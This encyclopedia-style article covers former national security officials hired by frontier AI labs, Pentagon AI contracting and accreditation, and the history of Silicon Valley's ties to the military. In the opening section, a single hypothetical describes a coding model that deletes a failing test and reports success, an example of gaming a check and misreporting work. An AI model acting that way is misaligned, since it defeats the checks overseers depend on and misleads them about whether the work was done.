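# Former national security, intelligence and military officials at frontier AI companies

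## The labs, the agencies and the terms of government work

On November 2, 2026, OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former US Secretary of the Army, as its senior counselor for national security modernization. Driscoll had left the Pentagon two months earlier (Rogelberg, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, 2026).

He joined a sizeable group. Since 2024 the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have hired former generals, Pentagon officials, White House aides, intelligence officers and FBI officials. They sit on boards, advise executives, run government sales, head security teams and make the labs' case in Washington. During the same years OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), Google and xAI all signed agreements with the US military.

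The hires coincided with the labs' turn to defense work. They may have driven that turn, or the labs may have already decided to sell to the military and needed people who knew how. Another question is how the hires affected alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits their developers intend.

Alignment is easy to confuse with competence or security. A coding model that cannot fix a bug lacks skill, while one that deletes the failing test and reports success is misaligned. If a spy copies the model, that is a security failure even if the model is perfectly aligned. A retired general might bring discipline and money to a lab's work on all three, or might shift the lab's attention from the model's behavior to spies.

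### The government customers

The biggest potential customer is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Its budget is nearly $1 trillion, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. Its armed services, combat commands and defense agencies all buy separately.

The most important government office for the labs has been the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Pentagon created it in 2022 by merging several existing AI efforts, as Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) recounts, and made it a central source of expertise and infrastructure for the military services. The office can also sign its own agreements, and did so with four labs in the summer of 2025, when it described its mission as speeding up the military's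 adoption of AI "from the boardroom to the battlefield" (CDAO, 2025).

The Department of War renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The change follows an order from President Trump that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," and it marks no technical milestone, as Vincent points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). Vincent also found that the office's redesigned website names only two of its officials. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command and intelligence. When an agency stops publishing who is in charge of what, people who already know become more valuable to companies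 that want to sell to it.

Two other customers, the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, are part of the Defense Department. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, while Cyber Command conducts military operations in cyberspace. Cyber Command bought "AI platform training" directly from OpenAI under an October 2025 agreement, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. By May 2026, the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The administration had earlier tried to ban Anthropic from government work, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

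The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is separate from the Pentagon. It gathers intelligence abroad, largely from human sources, and writes analysis for the president. It has long sought ties with Silicon Valley through In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investment fund for the intelligence agencies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that In-Q-Tel invested about $2 million in Palantir when it was a young data company. Palantir's software later made Anthropic's Claude available on classified networks.

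Three of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons and also do a great deal of other scientific research. OpenAI had already deployed its models at all three when it launched OpenAI for Government, an initiative that combined its public-sector business (OpenAI, 2025). The initiative also covered civilian customers such as NASA and the Treasury.

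The National Security Council (NSC) is the White House forum that coordinates foreign, defense and intelligence policy for the president. It is not a significant customer for the labs, but its staff draft the directives that set how quickly agencies adopt AI, and with what safeguards. A lab that hires a former NSC official gets someone who knows how the government makes policy. Knowing how it buys software is a separate skill, which people tend to learn at the Pentagon.

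### From a commercial model to a classified network

Anyone with a browser can use a commercial model, but the government keeps secret material on classified networks. These networks are separate from the public internet and admit only accredited products and people with security clearances. To get a model onto them, a lab needs five things, and it usually works on several at once.

A lab's usage policy, its published list of what customers may and may not do with its models, has to permit the work. When OpenAI took on its first large Pentagon project in June 2025, one of its officials told Breaking Defense that the company's policies prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. Under a rule like that, a military can still use the models for many other tasks, including paperwork, health care and cyber defense. This is the only one of the five requirements that a lab can meet alone,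 by revising its own policy.

The Department of War may want AI companies to place fewer limits on how it uses their models. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from May 2026, describes the newest deals as covering "lawful operational use." DefenseScoop (2026) noted that the deals followed a contract dispute with Anthropic over ethical limits on military AI. The Pentagon has published few details of the agreements, so their terms can't be determined from that phrase alone.

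A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model. For a model to answer questions about secret material, its weights must be on computers inside the secret network, in a cloud that the government has accredited. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's computing infrastructure, maintains the security guide for such clouds. Microsoft's *DoD IL5 overview* explains that the Pentagon can grant a provider that meets the requirements a provisional authorization to host military work.

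Authorizations come in impact levels, which rise with the sensitivity of the data. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has approval at Level 2 for its ordinary regions in the eastern and western United States, at Levels 4 and 5 for a separate government cloud, and at Level 6 for its Secret Region. The three main US grades of classified information are confidential, secret and top secret, according to DW. Level 6 covers material up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). To reach Level 6, a provider must meet the "High" baseline of FedRAMP, the government-wide security program for cloud services, and additional Pentagon controls, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*.

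Level 7 is less clearly defined. Breaking Defense calls it a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, and DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG* (2025) does not cover missions classified above secret, which fall under other rules. At any level, the authorization concerns the security of the cloud and does not assure that the model's answers are right.

A young company can skip much of this by using a partner's cloud, as Anthropic did in November 2024 when it joined with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to put Claude into secure government environments. R&D World describes that partnership and Claude Gov, a set of models for classified work that Anthropic introduced in June 2025. A partner brings accreditation, existing contracts and users, but the lab has less direct contact with those users and probably sees less of what they do with the answers.

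When a model on a secret network fails, a lab engineer without a clearance may not be able to look at the error, because it may contain classified information. Clearances take time, as government investigators go through a person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. People can't apply on their own, and need an agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor them. A company new to government work struggles to win classified contracts without cleared staff, but has no grounds for clearing its staff until it has classified work. One way around this is to hire people who already hold clearances.

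The fourth requirement is a contract vehicle, a legal instrument through which the government can pay. OpenAI's 2025 deals with the CDAO and with Cyber Command both used an other transaction agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Other Transaction (OT) Authority* notes that no statute or regulation defines the term, and describes such an agreement mainly by what it is not (a contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement).

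In an other transaction agreement, the two sides write the terms from scratch. Most federal purchases come under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook whose accounting and intellectual property requirements have kept many technology companies away. Other transactions fall outside it, so officials can tailor the terms to the project, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The type that matters most for the labs pays for a prototype. One way to qualify is to include a "nontraditional" defense contractor, a category broad enough to include Microsoft in GAO's list of large recipients. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, it can move to production without another competition.

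The Pentagon's spending commitments through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, and in March 2025 the defense secretary made the agreements the default for programs on its software acquisition track. GAO also found that the Pentagon does not systematically track how many prototypes lead to standard production contracts, so it cannot judge how well the method works. Frank Kendall, who once ran Pentagon acquisition and encouraged some use of the agreements, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they are also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. Because the agreements have so few fixed terms, a lot depends on who negotiates them, which is one reason a lab might want a former procurement official negotiating for it.

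News reports of these deals usually lead with the contract ceiling, the most an agreement can pay. The amount the government has committed, called obligated funds, can be far smaller. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) values OpenAI's agreement with the CDAO at $200 million, with $1,999,998 obligated at the time of award. Breaking Defense (2025) cautioned that full payment on such deals depends on options the office may never exercise. Cyber Command's agreement had a ceiling of $3.5 million, but HigherGov shows the whole sum as obligated, which is more than OpenAI's agreement had at award.

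Finally, someone inside an agency has to want the product. Pentagon cloud rules call this customer the mission owner. Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud providers, describes the mission owner as the organization that will use the product for its own work. The mission owner picks the task, finds the budget and is responsible for security on the government's side.

The military has not automatically embraced generative AI. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima in 2023 to study the technology, and it took almost 18 months to give guarded approval. In late 2024, the Marine Corps was still officially telling its people to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use," Breaking Defense reports.

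By May 2026 eight companies had approval for Levels 6 and 7: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, the startup Reflection, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. But Breaking Defense reported that several of the companies were still finalizing their contracts, and the Pentagon did not say when the models would reach the networks or what it would pay. Its unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, had drawn more than 1.3 million users in five months.

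### What a former official brings, and the five jobs

Former officials can shorten this route. Those who recently held a clearance can usually regain it faster than a newcomer can get a first one. Someone who has run a Pentagon budget knows which office has money and what it can approve. Former officials' contacts also help a lab find a sponsor, although ethics law temporarily restricts whom they may lobby. A skeptical colonel who ignored a salesperson may listen to a retired general who vouches for the product.

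Gwanhoo Lee, who chairs the information technology department at American University's business school, told Rogelberg that OpenAI hires senior officials to strengthen its relationship and business with the government. Lee is interpreting the company's motives as an outsider, but the job description fits his view reasonably well, since OpenAI expects Driscoll to help its teams understand what national security institutions need.

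Former officials also bring a way of seeing threats, and its value is harder to judge. People who have spent their careers on espionage or war planning tend to ask who might steal a technology and which rival might use it against the country. A lab full of machine learning researchers may badly need that habit, but it may also pick up what critics call a national-security framing, in which AI is mainly a matter of strategic rivalry and state power.

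How much a former official changes a lab depends on the job they hold. Some help govern the company through a seat on a body with formal authority over it. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led both the NSA and Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. OpenAI also placed him on the committee that makes recommendations to the board on critical safety and security decisions (OpenAI, 2024). Unlike directors, advisers have no vote, so their influence lasts only as long as executives listen to them. Driscoll is an adviser by title, but his duties include working with governments and allied institutions on modernization projects, which is close to sales.

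Selling in the strict sense means running the government business by finding sponsors, shaping projects and negotiating terms. Katrina Mulligan does this as head of national security at OpenAI for Government. In June 2025 she told a defense conference that the best ideas for military AI would come from service members themselves, and only once they had the technology in their hands. The remark, quoted in Washington Technology's *AI companies see openings to improve federal, defense operations* (2025), is both a view of how innovation happens and an argument for buying the technology.

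Guarding means protecting the lab itself, above all its model weights. The threats are foreign hackers and insider risk, the chance that employees or contractors will steal, leak or commit sabotage, by choice or under pressure. A lab that never sold anything to a government would still need people for this work, so a former FBI official in a security post is weak evidence that the lab wants defense contracts.

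The remaining job is arguing the lab's policy case to Congress, the White House and the public. Former officials are not the only people who do this. Washington Technology reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who came to AI from journalism, was the company's witness in June 2025 when it urged a House committee on China to build AI into national security work.

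## Silicon Valley and the national security establishment before the frontier labs

People were moving between the military and California's technology companies before Silicon Valley had its name, and many of the early connections ran through Frederick Terman, a Stanford engineering professor. Terman kept in touch with defense research circles in Washington before the Second World War. In 1942 he took charge of the Radio Research Laboratory, a secret civilian lab at Harvard that worked on defeating enemy radar. Villard suggests in *Frederick Emmons Terman* (1998) that his Washington contacts may have helped him get the job.

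Terman had previously managed a department of about five faculty members, and by the end of the war the laboratory had a staff of about 800. His associate director, A. Earl Cullum Jr., a consulting radio engineer with years of experience dealing with Washington officials, handled the military officers who did not want civilian help. Villard credits the pairing of Terman and Cullum with much of the lab's success.

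Terman returned to Stanford in 1946 as dean of engineering. Blank recounts in *The Secret History of Silicon Valley Part X* that Terman hired 11 of his wartime staff for a new electronics lab and used his military contacts to fund it. By 1947 the military was funding half of the engineering school's budget. In 1950 the Navy asked Stanford to go beyond basic research and build prototypes of electronic warfare systems for companies to manufacture. Five years later the combined lab had 100 people, more than half of them with security clearances.

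Terman also advised every major branch of the military while sitting on the boards of Hewlett-Packard and other electronics companies. The military listened to his advice on which contractors should mass-produce Stanford's designs. This was a conflict of interest, and it gave companies a strong reason to set up near Stanford. Tommy Davis, a veteran of the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime forerunner of the CIA, was part of this network. He financed a company that a Stanford researcher co-founded in 1957 to sell microwave tubes to the military, and in 1961 he co-founded one of the Valley's first venture capital firms.

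### William Perry, from both sides of the table

Sylvania was one of the companies that manufactured Stanford's receivers, at its Electronic Defense Laboratories in Mountain View. William Perry ran those laboratories before co-founding ESL, a maker of electronic reconnaissance systems, in 1964. For ten of his thirteen years as ESL's president, Perry was also a technical consultant to the Defense Department, according to his official biography, *Secretary of Defense William J. Perry* (1994).

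In 1977 William Perry became the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. *Dr. William J. Perry*, an official biography, describes the post as covering all weapons procurement and all research and development. Perry left in 1981 for Hambrecht & Quist, a San Francisco investment bank that specialized in technology companies. According to Stanford CISAC's *William J. Perry*, he returned as deputy secretary of defense in 1993 and was secretary from 1994 to 1997. Before becoming secretary, he had also sold to the Pentagon and advised it. Arthur Money, another ESL president, later became the department's chief information officer.

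David Packard, who had studied under Terman and co-founded Hewlett-Packard, spent less than three years as deputy secretary of defense under President Nixon. In 1986 he chaired a presidential commission on defense management, and Perry led its work on procurement. The commission recommended that the Pentagon buy more off-the-shelf commercial products. People who tell the story of Perry's "Last Supper" dinner often forget this, as *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) points out.

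That evening in 1993, Perry and Les Aspin, then defense secretary, hosted a dinner at the Pentagon for the heads of the largest defense contractors, whom they had invited without saying why. Norm Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, recalls in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023) that he asked Aspin what the occasion was, and Aspin told him he would find out in about 15 minutes and probably wouldn't like it. Perry then presented a graph. With the Cold War over, the budget was shrinking and could not support so many companies. He encouraged them to merge, and the Pentagon offered to reimburse some restructuring costs.

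Augustine called the dinner the Last Supper. *30 Years William Perry Reshaping the Industry* (Mehta, 2016) quotes a count in which 107 firms had become five by the end of the decade. Other counts start with fewer firms but end with the same five.

In a 2024 manifesto, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, argued that the dinner began a "Great Schism" in which consolidation drove founders and inventive engineers out of defense, and commercial innovation went on without the Pentagon. He proposed that the Pentagon buy faster and under fewer rules, a change that would benefit Palantir.

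Mullins disputes the history. She cites an estimate that the number of companies supplying key defense sectors had already fallen from 118,489 in 1982 to 38,007 in 1987. By the late 1980s, IBM and other mainly commercial firms were turning away from Pentagon contracts because they found the business risky. In 1992, before Clinton took office, a Pentagon official told executives that mergers were inevitable. The Clinton administration, in which Perry served, tried harder than most to bring in commercial technology. A 1994 law directed procurement officers to prefer commercial products where practicable. Palantir itself invoked that law when it sued the government over an Army contract in 2016, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

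Mullins herself once advised a deputy secretary of defense, but her dates are hard to reconcile with a split that began over dinner in 1993. She puts more weight on the government's loss of skilled buyers. The Pentagon's acquisition workforce shrank by half between 1989 and 1999. If she is right, companies later paid former officials partly for knowledge that had become scarce inside the government too.

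### In-Q-Tel and the start of Palantir

The CIA had its own trouble reaching startups, most of which had no interest in government contracts. Sue Gordon, a career CIA officer, led the creation of an investment fund to reach them. The fund became public in September 1999 as In-Q-It, with Gilman Louie, a video game executive, as its first chief executive, according to the CIA's history, *In-Q-Tel*. Gordon insisted on the Q, which refers to the gadget inventor in the James Bond films.

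The fund, soon renamed In-Q-Tel, invests public money. National Academies slides describe its five-year charter, its annual contract with a program of work, and its modest stakes in the companies it backs. Any returns go back into the fund's work.

An In-Q-Tel deal begins with an agency's need. A center based at the CIA passes the agency's problems to the fund, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals. The fund's staff then look for companies that might solve them, and examine around 1,000 a year, as German reports in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (2025). The technical vetting can be intense, and one chief executive remembered a group of PhDs sitting in his office for two or three months.

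If the company passes, In-Q-Tel invests in it, usually alongside ordinary venture capital firms. The investment is typically $1 million to $3 million, according to Fortune's *Venture capitalism for spy games* (2013). In-Q-Tel then arranges for an agency to pilot the product. The fund judges itself mainly on these pilots and on whether the agency adopts the product permanently.

German describes a pilot by Altaeros, a startup that had built an unmanned blimp to carry a communications antenna. The blimp tore apart during a demonstration for an agency that might buy it. The agency suggested stronger fabric from one of the military's existing suppliers, and the next version worked. A startup on its own would have struggled to get that advice, or to get the agency to attend the demonstration. In-Q-Tel's chief of staff, Yan Zheng, calls the fund a "translation layer."

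By 2025 the fund was receiving about $100 million a year and had helped launch more than 800 companies. It has said that commercial investors put in around $40 for every dollar it invested, though some of that money would presumably have come anyway. Its board has included Perry and Augustine, who both attended the 1993 dinner; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and partners from leading venture capital firms. Such a board can readily introduce people to each other, but it also creates conflicts of interest. In a few cases, members have had ties to companies that the fund backed.

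Palantir is the best-known of those companies, and In-Q-Tel's roughly $2 million was a small part of its early money. Peter Thiel and his venture fund largely covered the initial $30 million cost, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarized by Wikipedia. Truthdig's *How the Government Outsourced Intelligence to Silicon Valley*, a critical history, argues that the CIA helped far more by giving Palantir access to its databases, its technical experts and a list of prospective clients. In 2005, by that account, Palantir had no customers and no investor besides Thiel. By 2008 it was doing business with the government's national security agencies. It's impossible to know how Palantir would have fared without In-Q-Tel, but a company needs to understand intelligence work to sell software to spies, and few investors could have arranged for it to learn.

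### The chill and the repair

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed documents about the agency's surveillance, some of which relied on secretly tapping technology companies' networks. Companies with customers around the world now had both a grievance and a commercial reason to keep their distance from US intelligence. In 2016 Apple refused to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a shooting in San Bernardino, California, which killed 14 people. Apple said that helping would endanger its customers' privacy.

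Christian Brose, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, has written that people in Washington took the refusal as more evidence that Silicon Valley was "morally unserious," according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Brose later became chief strategy officer of Anduril, an autonomous weapons maker that In-Q-Tel had backed early on.

The Pentagon had already begun trying to repair the relationship. In April 2015 Ash Carter, the defense secretary, announced the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental in a speech at Stanford. The office, in Mountain View, would help technology companies get military contracts in months instead of years. Mehta notes that Carter regarded Perry as a mentor. The office was in some ways a return to what Perry had wanted in the 1980s.

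Lauren Dailey, an Army acquisitions officer whom the Pentagon had sent to the new unit, made its most useful discovery while reading a defense bill of more than 500 pages. She found a short passage that let successful prototypes go straight into production. This made other transaction agreements, the flexible deals that OpenAI would later sign, attractive to technology companies. Dailey's colleagues paired the agreements with an open call for pitches, in which the Pentagon described a problem and companies proposed solutions. Within about three years the unit had awarded $354 million across 104 contracts. The total was tiny by Pentagon standards, but the process gave startups a way to win contracts without personal connections to senior officers.

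Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, began chairing the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, in 2016, when he was still executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The board helped write the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI in 2019 and recommended wider use of other transaction agreements. Schmidt later also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, and pushed there for more spending and faster military adoption of AI. Critics objected that he was investing in AI startups through his own venture firm while he held these roles. He stood to gain if the government followed his recommendations, though they may well have been sincere.

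In September 2020 Amazon appointed Keith Alexander to its board. Alexander, a retired general, had led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, and was running the NSA when Edward Snowden disclosed its secrets in 2013. Seven years later, one of the largest technology companies was willing to be publicly associated with him. Amazon was by then a major supplier of cloud computing to the intelligence agencies, and was fighting in court over a Pentagon cloud contract that had gone to Microsoft. But it also had a great deal of data to protect, so the appointment doesn't by itself prove that Amazon wanted help selling to the government.

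### Project Maven

Executives' ties to the national security establishment did not always prevent employees from opposing military work. Project Maven, the Pentagon's first big attempt to use machine learning in intelligence and operations, began with software that analyzed video and images to monitor the Islamic State. Google was one of the contractors, and in 2018 thousands of its employees protested and some resigned.

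Few companies had closer formal ties to the Pentagon than Google. Eric Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board while sitting on the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google's executives saw opportunities in defense work, but they let the Project Maven contract lapse and banned the use of the company's AI for weapons. Google dropped that ban in 2025.

The employees had leverage because Google needed them more than it needed the contract. Machine learning engineers were scarce and could easily find work elsewhere, while the Pentagon was a minor customer for a company that made most of its money from advertising. A similar protest would probably achieve less at a company that depends on government revenue, or whose engineers joined knowing they would do military work.

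The protest also changed Google far more than it changed the military. For a time, Google's staff could decide whether their company worked on Maven, but the Pentagon could find other suppliers. Palantir, Anduril, Amazon Web Services and eventually Anthropic all worked on the program, which is now permanent.

### How wide was the divide?

Maven made the schism look real, and some prominent people treated it as a threat to the country. Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who founded the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, thought they were exaggerating. His 2020 report responded to the charge that Google's refusal to work on weapons was "treasonous," a charge Lofgren quotes in *Is there really a Silicon Valley/Military divide?* (2020). Poulson analyzed all the public data on federal contracts and subcontracts over four and a half years and ranked technology companies by their government work.

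The subcontracts matter because they let a technology company supply the military without appearing as the main contractor. Responsible Statecraft, drawing on Poulson's reporting, describes the supposed divide as chronically exaggerated and says defense contracts helped sustain the technology industry after the dot-com crash of 2000. Public records omit classified contracts, so they are more likely to understate these ties than overstate them.

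Contract records are good evidence of sales, but not of how engineers felt or which projects companies chose not to bid for. A company can sell the Army a lot of office software while its staff refuse to work on targeting. Sankar's complaint was largely about talent and ambition, and Poulson's data don't refute it, though they make it hard to believe that Silicon Valley and the Pentagon had stopped doing business.

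There was also a cultural distance, which predated the 1993 dinner. Joyner (2019), in *The Pentagon Is Flubbing Its Pitch to Silicon Valley*, traces the Valley's anti-military streak to the counterculture of the 1970s. Blank's history includes an earlier episode from 1969, when protesters against the Vietnam War occupied Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory, part of the research program that Terman had built.

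Olney (2019) emphasizes economic causes in *The Rift Between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon Is Economic, Not Moral*, and Dailey's experience supports that view. She said in 2021 that the Pentagon was not even an important minority buyer in Silicon Valley. For most of the period, a young company could do better by selling to consumers or other businesses than by spending years on a military contract. Moral objections decided the outcome at Google in 2018, but many other companies never faced the moral question because defense work wasn't worth the trouble.

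### What the frontier labs inherited

By the time the frontier labs wanted to sell to the military, many of the organizations and contracting methods they could use already existed. The Defense Innovation Unit had become permanent and now has a budget of nearly $1 billion. Pentagon lawyers already knew the type of agreement it used most. Palantir, through which Anthropic got onto classified networks, had spent years building software for intelligence analysts.

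The labs also inherited career paths between government and industry. Perry had moved back and forth between industry and the Pentagon, and Brose had gone from the Senate to a weapons company. People now move from industry into the military as well. In 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives, including Sankar, as officers.

The go-betweens had changed, however. Terman and Perry understood the technology because they had helped to build it, and their contacts in Washington grew out of that work. Alexander was a career officer who could offer Amazon his knowledge of intelligence, security and government. The frontier labs already had plenty of people who could build models, so they mostly looked for people like Alexander. In 2024, OpenAI gave a board seat to Paul Nakasone, who had held the same two commands as Alexander.

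## Who was hired, by which lab, and how the hires are counted

Katrina Mulligan, a former chief of staff to the Secretary of the Army, started at OpenAI four months before Nakasone. The table lists the best-documented national security veterans hired by OpenAI and Anthropic. A national security veteran here is someone who held a senior post in the military, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the NSC or a related part of government before joining a lab. Gabrielle Tarini is a borderline case because she was an aide.

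| Name | Last relevant government post | Lab | Job | Started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katrina Mulligan | Chief of staff to the Secretary of the Army | OpenAI | Head of national security, OpenAI for Government | February 2024 |
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA and commander of US Cyber Command | OpenAI | Board member | June 2024 |
| Sasha Baker | Acting under secretary of defense for policy | OpenAI | Head of national security policy | August 2024 |
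| Gabrielle Tarini | Aide to the assistant secretary of defense for Indo-Pacific security | OpenAI | National security policy | After August 2024 |
| Joseph Larson | Deputy chief digital and AI officer, Pentagon | OpenAI | Vice president, head of government | July 2025 |
| Connie LaRossa | Deputy assistant secretary, Department of Homeland Security | OpenAI | Lead for national security policy | Second half of 2025 |
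| Ari Mahairas | FBI official | OpenAI | Security | – |
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | OpenAI | Senior counselor | November 2026 |
| Michael Sellitto | Director for cybersecurity policy, NSC | Anthropic | Head of geopolitics and security | – |
| Tarun Chhabra | Coordinator for technology and national security, NSC | Anthropic | National security policy | 2025 |
| Joel Meyer | Deputy assistant secretary, Department of Homeland Security | Anthropic | Head of federal civilian business | By August 2026 |
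| James Baker | Director of the Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon | Anthropic | Strategist-in-residence | May 2026 |

Labs announce their most prominent hires and say little about the rest. Most of the dates for OpenAI hires come from *How OpenAI Hacked The Military-Industrial Complex* (Burke, 2026), an investigation for the news outlet The Lever. Many of the job titles come from conference biographies, which seldom give start dates, so dashes mark the missing dates. Mahairas and Tarini are the least documented hires. Burke mentions an unnamed hire whose old job matches Tarini's.

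OpenAI has recruited mostly from the Pentagon. Three of the four people listed at Anthropic had worked on the NSC staff: Chhabra, Sellitto and Meyer. Meyer was a director there before moving to Homeland Security, according to CSET's *Joel Meyer*. Anthropic may have cared more about policy experience and OpenAI more about procurement experience, but the sample is tiny, and Meyer's job at Anthropic is on the commercial side.

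A count limited to people who went straight from government to a lab would leave out Sellitto, Larson and LaRossa. Sellitto left the NSC in 2018 and helped run Stanford's institute for human-centered AI before joining Anthropic, according to SCAI's *Michael Sellitto*. Larson worked at Anduril between government and the lab. LaRossa represented national security clients at a lobbying firm and at a subsidiary of General Dynamics, then handled national security policy at Google, according to INSA's *Connie LaRossa*.

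Former officials are also hired for work other than sales. James Baker spent ten years running the Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term trends in war and technology. He joined Anthropic after President Trump ordered the company's withdrawal from federal service, according to Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026). His job is to lead analysis of how AI affects US institutions and competition with China.

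### The other labs

Before OpenAI hired her, LaRossa had this kind of job at Google, where she worked to maintain a "robust relationship" between the company and the national security agencies, according to the National Security Institute's *Connie LaRossa*.

At Meta, the closest equivalent is Alicia Romano, who advised the deputy national security advisor for cyber and emerging technology and now manages public policy for the company. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, counts her among nine former Biden officials at Meta. All nine came from the State Department or the White House.

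The same group lists Google, Microsoft and xAI among the important AI companies, but its published breakdown gives no figures for them. The missing figures don't show that these companies hired nobody. A count of former US officials would also be a poor measure for European companies such as France's Mistral, whose equivalent hires would probably come from the French defense ministry or intelligence services. It would also miss former British officials at Google DeepMind in London. OpenAI and Anthropic may well stand out partly because more people have looked at them.

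### The tracker of former Biden officials

The largest count is the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), which listed 98 people when it first appeared on August 3, 2026. A week later, the group put the total at over 100. Two days after that, it reported in a newsletter, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), that OpenAI had hired 22 of the former officials, Anthropic 14, Meta nine and Palantir three.

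Researchers built the list by searching for people who had worked in the executive branch under President Biden and were now employees or directors of AI companies. They judged seniority from each person's title and scope of work, and checked work histories against professional biographies and government records. The group invites corrections. The method is a sensible way to find names, but it does not measure how many national security veterans the frontier labs have hired.

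The main difference is which organizations count as AI companies. The tracker includes chipmakers, lobbying groups, consulting firms with AI clients and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI startups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together account for 45 people, less than half the total. The group also added "investment firms" to its definition in the second version, so some of the growth from 98 to over 100 may have come from that change.

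The tracker also covers every field of policy. One of Meta's nine, Steven Schram, went from the State Department to managing a child safety project. Anthropic's former Biden officials include Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on economic policy at the White House, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*. Two others, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee, were on the NSC staff. Their hiring is relevant to whether a lab has taken on a national security outlook, but Schram's probably isn't.

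The list covers only the Biden administration, so it omits anyone who served only under another president. That excludes Driscoll, a Trump appointee; Sellitto, who left government in 2018; and Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs. Makanju was an NSC director and held senior Pentagon and State Department posts during the Obama years, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Anna Makanju*. The group chose this limit because it wants to keep the people it lists out of powerful posts in a future Democratic administration.

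The tracker's most serious gap is the lack of a baseline. If a lab doubles its number of former officials while its staff grows fourfold, the count rises but their share of the staff halves. To show that a lab relies unusually heavily on former officials, a researcher would need its total hiring, or at least the size of its policy and government teams, and the same figures for similar companies. The tracker includes none of these figures, so its counts of 22 former officials at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic don't establish which company relies on them more.

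Another approach is to start with the officials and see where they went. In *Biden's AI Policy Team*, the technology news site Pirate Wires looked up 35 former Biden staffers who had worked on AI policy, and ten people from a Defense Department office. Most of the top people had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to the AI industry. This group is narrower than the tracker's, but the comparison is helpful because a list that includes only people who joined AI companies can give the impression that nearly everyone did.

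Any count based on public biographies will also tend to miss intelligence officers, who often have little public biography. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA. Even a careful search may miss some people with that background.

### The Lever's count

Burke reported in The Lever in April 2026 that OpenAI had hired over a dozen "government insiders" with national security experience. The investigation covers Republicans as well as Democrats and identifies 14 people by name or former job.

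Three of the 14 came from Congress. Matt Rimkunas and Meghan Dorn were aides to Senator Lindsey Graham, and Laphonza Butler, now an adviser to OpenAI, was a senator who sat on the homeland security committee. Burke acknowledges that the two aides had little experience in the executive branch. Two others handled press or communications, one for the NSC and one for a Pentagon office. The other nine held policy, legislative or command posts in the executive branch, though some were fairly junior.

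The magazine Jacobin reprinted the article as *OpenAI Is Bleeding Cash. Its Solution?*, with a subheading that refers to over a dozen "former defense bureaucrats." By Burke's account, only nine of the 14 had worked for the military or the Defense Department. (This group differs slightly from the earlier nine, since it includes the Pentagon communications staffer and excludes a Justice Department adviser.) The reprint adds no independent support for the number.

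Burke also understates Mulligan's seniority. The article describes her as a staffer to several senior Pentagon officials, including the assistant secretary responsible for special operations. According to Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan* and Sunnylands' *Katrina Mulligan*, she was that official's principal deputy, a much more senior position, and then became chief of staff to Army Secretary Christine Wormuth. Burke's article focuses on how her special operations contacts might benefit OpenAI, but her Army contacts were more recent. OpenAI has since also hired Wormuth's successor, Driscoll.

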